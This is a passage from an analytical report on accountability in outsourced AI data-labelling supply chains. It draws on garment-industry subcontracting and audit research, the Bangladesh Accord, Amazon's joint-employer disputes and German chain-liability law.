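A specialised vendor may do the work better than a lab would. A company that recruits and supervises lawyers all year is likely to be more skilled at it than a lab that needs them only occasionally. Tubaro and colleagues point to research on other industries, where long-term relationships let lead firms and suppliers exchange more information, manage risks together and learn from each other. They expect workers in such arrangements to be better informed and have clearer rules than people on an open marketplace. Software engineering also offers some support. Widder and Nafus cite studies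 in which modular programs needed fewer repairs and were easier to fix, though others found that too many small modules cause errors where the parts meet.

Contracts can also define duties more precisely than they would be defined inside a company. A lab's staff may share responsibility for a guideline so loosely that nobody is accountable for it, whereas a contract can require the vendor to train every rater on the full text and report the results by a certain date. Thompson admits that his remedy for the problem of many hands is to add more hands, provided that each has a clearly defined responsibility. For example, he approves of the US government's decision to split up the agency that had both promoted and regulated offshore drilling.

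Finally, a vendor is a legal person, so it can sign contracts, own assets and be sued. Several companies were involved when the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers, but a national commission still traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. The government held BP responsible for managing the clean-up and compensating victims. If the lead firm stays liable, subcontracting gives an injured person more companies to sue.

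Lead firms still bear some of the consequences. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains, but notes that organisations suffer reputational damage from problems that began elsewhere in the chain.

These arguments refute the claim that subcontracting by itself destroys accountability. *No One to Blame* (2026) goes too far in listing supply chains and outsourcing among the conditions under which "AI accountability cannot be achieved". Its framework also includes shared responsibility within a single organisation, so bringing the work in-house would not fully solve the problem. But the oil spill is a favourable example for defenders of subcontracting, because it was impossible to miss and a presidential commission investigated it. Even so, four years later the courts had not fully settled who was responsible. Few people would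 notice a bad labelling guideline, and a commission is unlikely to investigate one.

### When delegation keeps accountability

Whether a particular chain preserves accountability depends mostly on three conditions, which follow from the vendor's incentive to cut corners.

Accountability requires that the lead firm be able to find out who did the work and under which instructions. To hold the lead firm itself accountable, an outside forum, such as a court or a labour inspectorate, must be able to find this out too. Commercial confidentiality often prevents this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that confidentiality probably keeps companies from passing on what they know about risks, and that a company may not even realise it has created a risk.

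The right to sue a vendor is worth little if the vendor has neither money nor insurance, or if it closes when the client leaves. The small firms in Antananarivo that struggled to pay wages on time would have little money to pay damages, however carefully their contracts assigned the duties.

The buyer also has to bear some of the consequences, because otherwise it has little reason to pay for checking. This is why the same chain can work well for one purpose and badly for another. Poor labels give the lab a worse model, so it has a strong motive to find out what went wrong. When workers are underpaid, the lab loses nothing directly and may even get a lower price. The model's values fall in between, because bad advice harms users first and affects the lab only later, through complaints and lost customers.

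Where these conditions fail, somebody has to decide how to divide responsibility. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing it according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. In data work, this would make the company that set an impossible deadline responsible for it, even if another company employs the workers. Courts sometimes reach a similar result when they treat a client as a joint employer. The test is fair, but the companies could spend years arguing about one another's shares. That is one attraction of strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of fault. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, the many-hands problem has already led people to argue for strict liability for algorithmic systems.

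### Is the layering deliberate?

*Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for GIZ, the German government's development agency, states that the outsourcing of AI labour is "engineered to allow evasion of accountability". It argues that intermediaries put legal and physical distance between lead firms and workers, and that lead firms spread their responsibilities across countries to insulate themselves from subcontractors' misconduct. It compares the result with the garment industry before the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013.

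The Aapti researchers interviewed experts, reviewed published work and held consultations in Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia. Participants in all three regions described low pay, harm to mental health and intrusive surveillance, and saw opaque subcontracting as a cause. This is good evidence of how subcontracting chains affect the people at the bottom, but we can learn little from it about why anyone built them. The researchers also name cost reduction as the basic reason for outsourcing, and a company that only wanted cheaper labels could create the same gap in responsibility without intending to.

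In *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, Ahmad (2026) also considers the layering deliberate, but emphasises control more. An employer buys people's time without knowing how much useful work they will do. Ahmad argues that technology companies pass this uncertainty to particular subcontractors, who keep up productivity and reduce resistance. Ahmad also thinks secrecy about the client makes it harder for data workers to organise than it has been for garment workers, who have won some agreements through their unions.

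Ahmad, however, sees the subcontractors as having some independence. The outsourcing firm Cognizant stopped moderating content for Meta in 2020, partly because of bad publicity and partly because Meta's tight control kept it from moving into more valuable work. Other large contractors took over the project. In Hyderabad, Cognizant transferred most of its workforce to another firm, and Ahmad writes that such transfers rarely improve workers' conditions. Cognizant's departure did not make anyone answer for how the work had been organised.

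There is some direct evidence that companies consider liability when they design these arrangements. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI service providers typically claim in their contracts to be data "processors", a role with lighter legal duties, even where EU law probably makes them "controllers". They also argue that companies send labelling abroad partly to take advantage of weaker privacy and labour laws. Sharing liability was also one of the attractions of the French voice-assistant chain. These examples make it likely that avoiding responsibility is one motive among several, but they cannot show that it is the main one or how often it is decisive.

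Responsibility can get lost without bad intent. Widder and Nafus found people who sincerely believed that responsibility lay elsewhere, Sharma and Molamohammadi describe failures among companies that try to comply, and the four-tier calculation does not assume that anyone acts in bad faith. Intent matters more for choosing a remedy. A lab that lost track of its subcontractors by accident may welcome better records, but one that prefers not to know will keep them only if it is forced to.

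People can also be to blame for harm they did not intend, because they can be responsible for leaving a bad structure in place. Thompson argues that those who know an arrangement is likely to cause harm, and have the power to change it, may be responsible for the harm if they don't act, whether they designed the arrangement or inherited it. If one of Microsoft's vendors is found to be underpaying people, Microsoft cannot say that it had no reason to look, because it mentioned low wages in its own risk assessment.

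## What did the garment industry learn about hidden subcontractors and audits?

Clothing brands have claimed not to know about their subcontractors for far longer than AI companies have. On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Bangladesh full of garment workshops, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Brands Can Anticipate Unauthorized Subcontracting of Apparel Manufacturing* reports that after this and similar accidents, investigators found well-known companies' clothes in the ruins, and the companies said they had never authorised production there.

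Unauthorised subcontracting occurs when a supplier passes work to a third party without the buyer's consent. For a long time nobody knew how common it was, because suppliers who did it had little reason to report it.

### Orders that went somewhere else

The best figures come from a company in Asia that matches clothing buyers with factories. After Rana Plaza, one of its divisions began recording which orders the factories had sent to workshops outside its authorised list. In *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2021) analysed its records of 32,477 orders that 226 factories delivered to 30 buyers between October 2013 and May 2014. Most of the clothes were for lesser-known North American brands. The factories had sent 36.4% of the orders to unauthorised workshops without telling the buyer.

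The middleman found out about the subcontracting through ordinary quality control. Its staff inspected each order against the specifications, and a factory that had sent the work elsewhere told the inspector where to go. The inspectors could therefore see subcontractors that the brands could not. The company started recording the factories' answers without telling them, and it punished nobody.

Of the 226 factories, 128 never diverted an order, 72 did so sometimes and 26 diverted every order. In *Four Myths About Unauthorized Subcontracting* (2021), a shorter article by the same researchers, industry insiders call the worst offenders "mock factories", which have passed buyers' audits but make nothing. Getting rid of them is an obvious first step, but the 26 handled so few orders that they accounted for only about 18% of the diverted ones. The rest came from the 72 factories that subcontracted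 some of the time.

Caro and colleagues therefore looked at what made one order more likely to leave the factory than another. Their model gives every factory its own baseline, so that in effect it compares a factory's orders with each other. In simplified form:

chance of diversion = factory's baseline + 0.31 × (1 if the factory diverted its previous order, otherwise 0) + effects of price, lead time, buyer, product and order size

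The strongest predictor of whether a factory diverted an order was whether it had diverted the previous one. After a diverted order, the next was 31 percentage points more likely to be diverted too, which nearly doubles the average rate of 36%. The researchers think the main reason is capacity. A factory accepts more work than it can handle, perhaps because it fears losing the buyer if it refuses, so it sends out the overflow and is still overloaded when the next order arrives. But the researchers could not rule out that managers sometimes sent out consecutive orders together because they were for the same garment in two colours.

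Price had a smaller effect than accounts blaming greedy brands suggest. When a buyer paid 25% less than the factory's usual price for that garment type, the chance that the order was diverted rose by about 3 percentage points. Orders for major brands were 8 percentage points less likely to be diverted, possibly because suppliers expect more trouble if something goes wrong. The estimate for major brands rests on only about 700 orders, or 2.2% of the total.

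Factories diverted 24% of rush orders to hidden subcontractors, compared with 38% of orders with a lead time of more than two months. Urgent orders tend to be fashion items that informal workshops struggle to make, whereas buyers can order plain T-shirts months ahead and almost any workshop can sew them.

The differences between countries were larger still. Factories in China diverted 48% of their orders, those in Vietnam more than 54%, and those in Bangladesh, where the world's attention was then fixed, only 0.15%. It is unclear whether that attention lowered the Bangladeshi figure, because the data begin six months after the collapse and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

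### Could the brands have known?

To see whether buyers could have predicted the diversions, Caro and colleagues fitted simple models to the earlier orders and tested them on the later ones. They repeated the test with different cutoff dates, so the results are ranges.

| Information used | Share of later orders predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "not diverted") | 48–62% |
| Details of the order, such as price and lead time | 51–67% |
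| Order details and the factory's past record | 82–85% |
| Order details and whether the factory diverted its last order | 92–94% |

Used alone, the details of an order barely help predict whether it will be diverted. A model given only those details caught between a fifth and a third of the diverted orders, and overall it did little better than guessing "not diverted" every time. Nearly all the predictive power comes from knowing what the factory did before.

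The paper's best-known result is that a buyer "using information at his disposal" could correctly predict whether an order would be subcontracted more than 82% of the time. That result applies to the middleman, which had the factories' records because it had begun to keep them. A brand that had never asked where its clothes came from had only the order details, and could truthfully say that it did not know which orders had gone to hidden subcontractors. But it could not say that there was no way to find out, because its own agent's inspectors were visiting those subcontractors.

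A brand could also have estimated the risk for factories with no record. Using only a supplier's visible characteristics, the researchers correctly predicted whether it would subcontract without permission in 63% to 80% of cases. Suppliers that made many different kinds of garment were among the riskier ones, and *Four Myths* advises buyers to be wary of a factory that claims it can produce anything.

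Thompson's test for negligence was whether mistakes of that kind were likely, and a rate of more than one order in three meets it. So even if a brand did not know where a particular shirt was made, its ignorance is a weak defence of the system it set up.

The study covers only one division of one middleman for eight months, and Caro and colleagues decline to generalise to the whole industry. It also contains nothing about conditions at the subcontractors. They write in *Four Myths* that many of the unauthorised factories in China met higher safety standards than the average workshop in Bangladesh but lacked the resources to complete the paperwork. When an order is diverted, the buyer loses the chance to check conditions at the factory that makes it.

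### What auditors find, and who pays them

Brands check their suppliers mainly through audits, in which an inspector, usually from a paid outside firm, compares a factory's conditions with the brand's code of conduct. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

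In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) recount this case and then analyze nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, using data from one of the world's largest auditing firms. Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The true number of violations is unknown, so the researchers compared different teams' audits of the same factory. The firm assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably did not send the strictest ones to the worst factories.

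Auditors reported 8% fewer violations, or about 0.6 fewer per visit, when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit instead of the buyer. Teams that included someone who had been to the factory before reported 4% fewer. All-female teams found 6% more than all-male teams, and mixed teams found 7% more. Seven extra courses in auditing skills were associated with about one additional violation, while a graduate degree made no detectable difference. Surprisingly, arriving unannounced made no detectable difference either, although the estimate was slightly in the expected direction.

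These effects are modest. A buyer that paid for its own audits and sent a new, well-trained, mixed team each time would get a more complete report, but perhaps with only one or two more violations. A factory's second audit found nearly one fewer violation than its first, and its fourth found nearly three fewer. This decline is harder to interpret, because some factories had presumably fixed what the auditors found, while others may have learned what auditors look for.

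A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found much larger effects, though it concerned pollution, not labour. The state requires highly polluting plants to hire a private firm to carry out a yearly audit, and the firm's staff visit three times during the year to measure emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them. The formal safeguards were strict, since the regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running.

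The researchers worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant below the legal limit, and many of the invented figures were just under it. The reform cut these false readings by 80%, to about 6% of all readings. The same auditors reported more honestly at plants in the reformed system than at their other clients, so the improvement did not come from choosing better auditors. The plants also reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

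These results don't show that changing the payer is ten times as powerful in Gujarat as in garment factories. Duflo and colleagues changed four things at once and cannot say how much each contributed, while Short and colleagues isolated the effect of who pays. The outcomes also differ, because a pollution reading has a correct value that a second engineer can measure and a supervisor's bullying doesn't. The most useful lesson from Gujarat is probably the repeated readings. They raised the chance of getting caught, which was part of the earlier calculation about cutting corners, and the engineers had to repeat only one reading in five.

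Both studies leave out a major problem with auditing subcontracted work. An auditor goes to the address on the contract, so if the work has moved elsewhere, even an honest audit will describe the wrong factory. More audits may make this worse. Caro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Plambeck and Taylor in which a supplier that can hide its subcontracting responds to stricter checking by hiding it better.

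### What Nike's suppliers show

Nike tried harder than most companies to make auditing work. Through the 1980s and 1990s, critics accused it of profiting from low wages and child labour at factories it did not own. Its managers at first replied that the workers were not Nike's employees, but in 1992 the company adopted a code of conduct for suppliers. By the mid-2000s it had 90 compliance staff for more than 800 factories. After scandals over outside auditors, it used its own staff for the most thorough inspections, which took 48 hours and covered more than 80 items, though Nike always announced them in advance.

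In the first round, 575 factories scored an average of 65 out of 100, with scores ranging from about 20 to about 90. Factories in the Americas averaged 77 and those in South Asia 58, but scores also varied widely within regions. All these suppliers had signed the same brand's code, so the code alone did not determine how a factory treated its workers.

A later Nike programme encouraged clothing suppliers in 11 developing countries to change how they worked by adopting lean manufacturing, which cuts waste and relies more on workers' skills. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2017) compared factories that adopted it with those that had not, in a study of more than 300. Violations of labour standards, mostly concerning wages and working hours, fell by 15 percentage points, but health and safety did not improve.

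That split makes sense if long hours are partly a symptom of bad planning. A factory that schedules its work properly needs less overtime, but better scheduling gives it no particular reason to install a fire door. The split also fits what Caro and colleagues found about overloaded factories. A former Nike executive told them that unauthorised subcontracting happens "in moments of duress", so a buyer must know its factories' capacity. Nike holds regular supplier conferences for that purpose.

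### The Bangladesh Accord

After Rana Plaza, clothing brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, tried a contract instead of voluntary auditing. They signed the five-year Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh in May 2013. Independent engineers would inspect the factories and publish their findings. Brands had to ensure that suppliers could afford repairs, through prices, loans or other means, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. They also agreed to keep their orders roughly steady for the first two years, where commercially viable, so that factories would not lose customers for disclosing safety defects.

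If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a national court to enforce the award. In 2016 they brought two cases against brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, complaining that suppliers had missed repair deadlines and that the brands had not helped pay for the repairs. Both ended in settlements, one for $2.3 million. Some North American companies preferred a separate scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which unions did not sign.

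Campaigners had to fight to keep the brands legally liable when the agreement expired in 2021, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Campaigners and labour activists celebrate new Accord on health & safety* (2021). The successor now also covers Pakistan. By September 2026 it had 300 signatories, the most so far. The International Accord says their suppliers include more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers. In Bangladesh, a separate body called the RMG Sustainability Council has run the inspections, training and complaints system since 2020, according to the International Accord's *Over 100 brands sign the Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

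A gas cylinder exploded at a textile factory in Ashulia, near Dhaka, on 20 September 2026. The International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* credits the programme with safety improvements at more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh, but acknowledges that "hundreds of factories have yet to fully remediate the identified safety hazards". The statement came 13 years after the first agreement. The current Bangladesh agreement runs to the end of December 2026, and the brands and unions are preparing to negotiate its renewal.

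Independent evidence on the Accord is limited despite its fame, and the best experiment concerns the Alliance. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers who look for hazards, but many existed only on paper. Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia, worked with 29 Alliance companies that enforced the rule at a randomly chosen half of 84 factories for nearly a year. The share of committees that had ever carried out a risk assessment rose from about 15% to nearly 60%, according to a research brief from Columbia Business School. Safety improved only a little, and Boudreau found no loss of wages, jobs or productivity. The gains came in well-managed factories. In badly managed ones, compliance and safety did not improve, and workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

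Across the industry, the working paper *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2019) found more sick leave and some improvements in safety, but fewer written contracts. It measured the combined effect of everything that followed Rana Plaza. Among these changes, the published version (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) lists a higher minimum wage, high-profile audits and buyers' growing reluctance to let work go to smaller factories. They came at about the same time as the Accord, so it is hard to isolate what the Accord achieved.

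Some critics think the safety agreements cost too much. The Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that they slowed the growth of an industry that offers Bangladeshis their main way out of extreme poverty. This objection is serious, because safety rules don't help a worker whose factory closes. Boudreau's results are somewhat reassuring, but they don't settle the matter because they concern safety committees, which cost much less than new staircases.

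The Accord has two other weaknesses that affect subcontracting. It covers factories that supply its signatories, and a workshop that a supplier uses secretly can easily stay off the list of those factories. It also binds only companies that choose to sign, so unions cannot use it to take other companies to arbitration. When brands and unions renewed the Pakistan agreement, four brands that buy there, including Hugo Boss and LPP, indicated that they would stay out, which IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* calls "completely unacceptable".

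### Luxury goods in Milan

Hidden subcontracting also occurs in luxury goods made in Italy. Since 2024, prosecutors in Milan have traced expensive clothes and bags to Italian workshops where, they say, people worked very long hours for very little money. Courts responded by placing several companies under judicial administration, in which an appointed administrator supervises part of the business while it keeps operating. Units of Armani and Dior were among the first. The measure is preventive, and a court can order it without convicting the company.

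In July 2025 the Milan court imposed it on Loro Piana, a cashmere brand owned by the French group LVMH. According to the court, Loro Piana had ordered jackets from a company that had no means of making them. That company passed the order to a second firm, which also had no factory and turned to Chinese-owned workshops. Both intermediaries closely resemble the "mock factories" that Caro and colleagues heard about in Asia, and a visit to either to count sewing machines should have raised suspicion. The court concluded that Loro Piana had negligently failed to supervise its suppliers. Loro Piana replied that its supplier had concealed the subcontractors in breach of contract, and that it cut the supplier off within 24 hours of finding out.

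In the inquiry into the shoemaker Tod's, by contrast, prosecutors allege that the company knew about conditions at its suppliers because audits had warned it, and that it ignored the warnings. Reports of the inquiry describe supply chains of up to seven levels. Tod's has said that it obeys labour law and checks its workshops. If the allegations are proved, the failure came after the audits, when Tod's should have acted on the findings even if that meant giving up a cheap supplier.

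Such measures can also be reversed, as in 2026, when a ruling lifted the control imposed on two other clothing companies, Aspesi and Dama (the maker of Paul & Shark). An order made early in an inquiry is evidence that a court or prosecutor saw a serious risk, but it is weaker evidence than a judgment after a full trial. The Italian cases show how a supply chain can look on paper while nobody at the top sees the workshop, but they don't show how common such chains are, because prosecutors choose their targets.

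### From sewing to labelling

Some of this carries over fairly directly to AI training data work. A data vendor that suddenly needs two hundred Portuguese speakers is much like a factory with too many orders, and it is just as afraid of turning a client away. If the pattern from clothing holds, a lab would learn more about the risk of hidden subcontracting from a vendor's current workload and past subcontracting than from its price. Giving vendors notice of large projects would also work better than adding another clause forbidding subcontractors. Nobody has published a dataset for data work equivalent to those 32,477 orders, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds.

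The counterparts of the middleman's inspectors are the reviewers whom vendors employ to check labels and answer annotators' questions. Some of them must know when a batch has come from another company. A lab could start by asking them, as the middleman did, without threatening anyone. It might learn less once vendors realised that the answers had consequences.

Repeated readings would transfer best to AI data work. A lab can have its own staff redo a random sample of labels and compare the results, much as the engineers did in Gujarat, and it needs no travel budget. But this only tests the quality of the labels. To check pay or exposure to violent material in the same way, someone independent has to talk to a random sample of workers, whose confidentiality agreements may forbid them to answer.

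Factory inspection is poorly suited to AI data work. An auditor can visit an outsourcing firm's office in Nairobi, but a freelance annotator works at home, and the relatives who share an account in Antananarivo may work in a cybercafé. The main dangers are also different. The engineers' building inspections that made the Accord credible would reveal little about low pay, sudden dismissal or hours of disturbing images.

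Data work can also relocate much faster than garment production. A brand that leaves a clothing factory has to find machines, stock and trained workers elsewhere. A vendor can open a labelling project to people in another country by changing a setting, so a list of approved sites might be out of date within a day. This weakens any agreement modelled on the Accord, which improved particular buildings. The next customer's workers can still use a new fire door after a brand leaves, but Appen's workers stopped benefiting from the raise they had won on Google's project once Google left.

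Public pressure is also harder to apply in data work. Brands signed the Accord partly because clothes bearing their names were found in the rubble. A preference label doesn't show which company it was made for, and many data workers never learn who the client is. Anyone proposing an accord for data work would first have to identify the companies that should sign it.

Data work has one large advantage over garment work for auditing, because every task leaves a digital log with an account, a start time and an end time. Suppose a comparison takes about four minutes to do properly, and one account submits 400 in a day. That is nearly 27 hours of work, so either several people are sharing the account or someone is not reading the answers. Hidden subcontracting in the clothing industry is harder to detect from a desk. Logs could also make pay easier to check. Garment auditors take courses in spotting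 falsified payrolls, whereas a data-work platform could divide what it paid for each task by the time spent on it and publish the hourly rate.

The rate would be overstated if the log left out unpaid time, such as time spent reading guidelines or waiting for tasks. A log also identifies an account, not the person using it, and a VPN can disguise that person's location. Closer monitoring would fix some of these problems but harm workers, and that harm is the subject of the lawsuits over Mercor's alleged computer surveillance.

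The vendor also usually holds the log and gives the client only a stripped-down version. A lab that relies on the vendor's summary is roughly where the Gujarat regulator was before the reform, when it read figures from auditors hired by the polluters. The lab could demand the full records for a random fifth of the tasks and have an outsider contact the workers who did them, as long as those workers could speak freely and the vendor did not know in advance which tasks would be chosen.

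## When does the law make a client answer for a subcontractor's workers?

Amazon tracks where the drivers who deliver its parcels are and how long they spend at each stop, yet it maintains that other companies employ them. It can't claim ignorance of these workers, as clothing brands could of the workshops that sewed their shirts, so the legal fight over delivery work has been about control more than knowledge. That fight is a useful precedent for AI labs, which also write detailed instructions for people they don't employ.

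### Amazon's delivery contractors

Over the past decade Amazon has hired thousands of small companies, which it calls delivery service partners, to run its vans. Their drivers deliver about 20 million packages a day in 19 countries. According to *What Trump Delivered for Amazon* (Eidelson, 2026), the best view of the system came from thousands of pages of company records that the US labour board collected for a case about one contractor, Battle-Tested Strategies of Palmdale, California. Johnathon Ervin, an Air Force veteran, owned the business, and Amazon was its only customer.

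The contractor is formally the drivers' employer. It recruits and pays them, and according to Amazon it decides how many routes to run and who drives them. It may also work for other clients. At trial, Amazon's lawyer pointed out that nothing in the contract stopped Ervin from paying $25 an hour, as long as he found the extra money himself.

Amazon sets most of the rest. Its software draws the routes and assigns the packages. Amazon also controls the AI cameras in the vans, ranks each contractor's drivers, approves new hires and can "deactivate" a driver, which bars them from delivering its packages. It prescribes seven steps for each delivery and forbids drivers from wearing their Amazon hats backward. When fewer than 95% of Ervin's staff followed the uniform rules for several weeks, Amazon cut the per-package rate it paid his company.

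Amazon disputes parts of this account. It says there are no fixed quotas, drivers can change the order of their stops, and a few trained staff review camera footage only after a safety event. Ervin is suing Amazon, and the dozen other drivers Eidelson interviewed are a small sample. The contracts and manuals are stronger evidence, as is an email in which a law firm whose fees Amazon subsidised told Ervin that Amazon's own requirements caused many, if not most, of the drivers' complaints.

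### Why the test turns on control

A joint employer is a second company that the law treats as an employer because it controls the work. In the United States, the consequences depend on the statute. Under the National Labor Relations Act, which covers unions, a joint employer may have to bargain with the workers. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, which covers minimum wages and overtime, it can owe them unpaid wages.

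The focus on control comes from an old distinction in the law of agency. A master could tell a servant how to do the work, and so answered for the servant. Someone who hired an independent tradesman bought only the result. In union cases, control also matters because workers gain little by bargaining with a company that cannot change their terms. When Michael Leib, one of the Palmdale drivers, wanted a raise, Ervin had to ask Amazon for the money, and Leib didn't get the raise.

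Lawyers disagree about whether the right to control workers is enough to make a company their joint employer, or whether the company must also use that right. The National Labor Relations Board's 2023 rule would have counted powers that a company had reserved in a contract but never exercised. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect, and the board restored its 2020 text in February 2026 in *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026). Under that text, a company is a joint employer only if it exercises direct control over at least one of eight terms of employment.

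| Term | Direct control | Not direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Setting the workers' rate of pay | Reimbursing the contractor's costs, even with a cap on wages |
| Benefits | Choosing the plans or their level | Letting the contractor join the client's plans at arm's length |
| Hours | Setting work schedules or overtime | Stating when it needs the service |
| Hiring | Deciding which individuals get the jobs | Asking for more staff, or setting minimal standards |
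| Discharge | Deciding to end someone's employment | Refusing to let someone continue on the contract |
| Discipline | Deciding to suspend or punish someone | Reporting misconduct to the contractor |
| Supervision | Telling workers how to do the work, or appraising them | Routine instructions on what to do, where and when |
| Direction | Giving individuals their schedules, positions and tasks | Describing the project or setting its deadline |

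The control must be regular and have real consequences, and whoever alleges joint employment has to prove it. Reserved powers and indirect influence can only reinforce evidence of direct control. Setting a contract's objectives, ground rules or expectations does not count even as indirect control.

Deactivation is Amazon's harshest power over drivers, but under this rule it may be among the least useful to a union. It looks like dismissal to a driver, but because the contractor can keep the driver on its payroll, deactivation probably falls under the exception for refusing to let someone continue on the contract. That distinction means little when the contractor has only one customer. Wages are also a weak point for the union, because Amazon paid Ervin per package and Ervin paid the drivers.

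The union's best argument is that Amazon supervises the drivers. It ranks them individually, runs a multiday training programme for new ones and tells them how to greet customers. Andrew Elmore, a law professor who has reviewed hundreds of companies' vendor and franchise contracts, calls the evidence of joint employment "unusually strong". David Weil, whose idea of the fissured workplace describes this kind of arrangement, agrees: "If you are that deeply involved, congratulations, you have responsibility". The evidence might well be enough even under the narrower rule.

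The test for unpaid wages is less settled. Federal wage law has had no regulation on joint employers since 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Joint Employer Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), which proposed a new one in April. An earlier proposal by the department weighed four factors: whether the second company hires or fires the worker, controls schedules or conditions, sets pay, and keeps the employment records.

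The test is broader for farm work, because farmers have long used labour contractors to supply harvest crews. A farmer who can direct the work or determine the pay is a joint employer of the contractor's crew. The test for migrant and seasonal farmworkers also includes whether the work is repetitive, whether it takes little training, and whether it is integral to the business. Much picture labelling would meet those criteria, but the statute covers only agriculture.

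### The Palmdale case and its aftermath

Ervin's drivers joined the Teamsters in 2023, and he recognised the union. Amazon had already told him that it was ending his contract. Amazon says it did so because of repeated safety violations, including faulty brakes, while Ervin says the company was retaliating against him.

In August 2024 the labour board's regional director in Los Angeles found merit in a claim by delivery drivers at a Palmdale contractor that Amazon was their joint employer and had unlawfully refused to bargain. The finding was closer to a decision to prosecute than to the verdict suggested by the Los Angeles Times headline, *Delivery drivers at third-party company in Palmdale are Amazon employees, NLRB finds* (2024). FreightWaves' *Second regional NLRB office rules that Amazon, delivery service partners employ drivers* reports a similar preliminary finding by another regional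 office about a different contractor, MJB.

The government kept pursuing the Palmdale case after Donald Trump returned to office. At the trial in September 2025, its lawyers argued that Amazon had "overwhelming control" over the drivers (OnLabor, 2026). In December a federal appeals court refused to halt the proceedings, according to FreightWaves' *Amazon loses court fight over NLRB process involving DSPs*. That month the Senate also confirmed a new general counsel for the board, Crystal Carey, who had represented Amazon in private practice. In April 2026 her office proposed to settle.

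The settlement gives two weeks' pay to each eligible driver and dispatcher, an estimated 84 people, without Amazon admitting to being their employer. FreightWaves' *Amazon scores big win at NLRB over whether it’s a joint employer* puts the total at about $250,000, assuming pay of $1,500 a week. An administrative judge approved the deal in May. Amazon said the judge had found it reasonable and had noted major gaps in the case. The Teamsters (2026) called the contractor model "a scam to avoid accountability" and asked the National Labor Relations Board for permission to appeal. The board's public case file, *Amazon.com Services, LLC and its agent Amazon Logistics, Inc*, still listed the case as open in early August, with no ruling on that request.

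House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2026) complained in a letter to Carey that a second settlement, in June, also spared Amazon joint-employer liability. The board is unlikely to become friendlier to unions soon. The Senate confirmed a third Republican member in August, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicts that the board will rethink precedents from the Biden years. The Service Employees International Union is still challenging the 2020 rule in a federal appeals court (James and Blakely, 2026, *NLRB Withdraws 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard in "Ministerial" Action*). Another charge, filed in July 2026 and also open, names Amazon as the single or joint employer of a New York contractor's workers.

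After years of litigation, the labour board has not ruled on whether Amazon is the drivers' joint employer. The union's supporters have turned to New York City's proposed Delivery Protection Act, which would avoid the joint-employer test by making companies like Amazon hire their delivery workers directly. Wuthmann (2026), in *NYC Council bill pits Amazon against Teamsters union*, reported in November that a majority of the council supported the bill and that the mayor had promised to sign it. Amazon and its allies, including the National Urban League, say the bill would wipe out a network of small businesses.

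### Liability without control in Germany

Germany takes a different approach to parcel delivery, called chain liability. A company higher in the chain guarantees certain debts of the company below it, whether or not it controlled the work, so a claimant doesn't have to prove who designed the route or trained the driver.

The German parcel law, the Paketboten-Schutz-Gesetz, took effect in November 2019 and concerns social insurance contributions. If a subcontractor doesn't pay contributions for its drivers, the insurance funds can collect them from the parcel company that hired it, once they have sent the subcontractor a reminder and the deadline has passed. The parcel company has a defence if it had good reason to believe that the subcontractor was paying, which a clearance certificate from the funds can establish. This liability normally extends one contractual step down, but it goes further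 if the parcel company inserted a middleman mainly to escape it.

Germany's minimum wage law covers unpaid wages across industries. A driver whose employer pays less than the minimum can claim the difference from a company further up the chain, even if that company chose the subcontractor carefully. The company is liable only up to the minimum wage, though. If the minimum is €14 an hour and a driver who is contracted to earn €18 receives €10, the company owes €4 an hour before deductions. The driver has to pursue the subcontractor for the other €4.

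It is hard to say how well the parcel law works. In 2023 the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, called for a ban on subcontracting in parcel delivery, so many state governments evidently thought liability was not enough. Germany had already banned subcontracting in the core work of large meat companies in 2021. But judging the parcel law requires comparing how many contributions went unpaid before and after it, and the Bundesrat's call doesn't show that.

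One advantage of chain liability for data work is that workers could claim against a company higher in the chain when a small vendor runs out of money. A lab that might have to pay would also have a reason to check its vendors beforehand.

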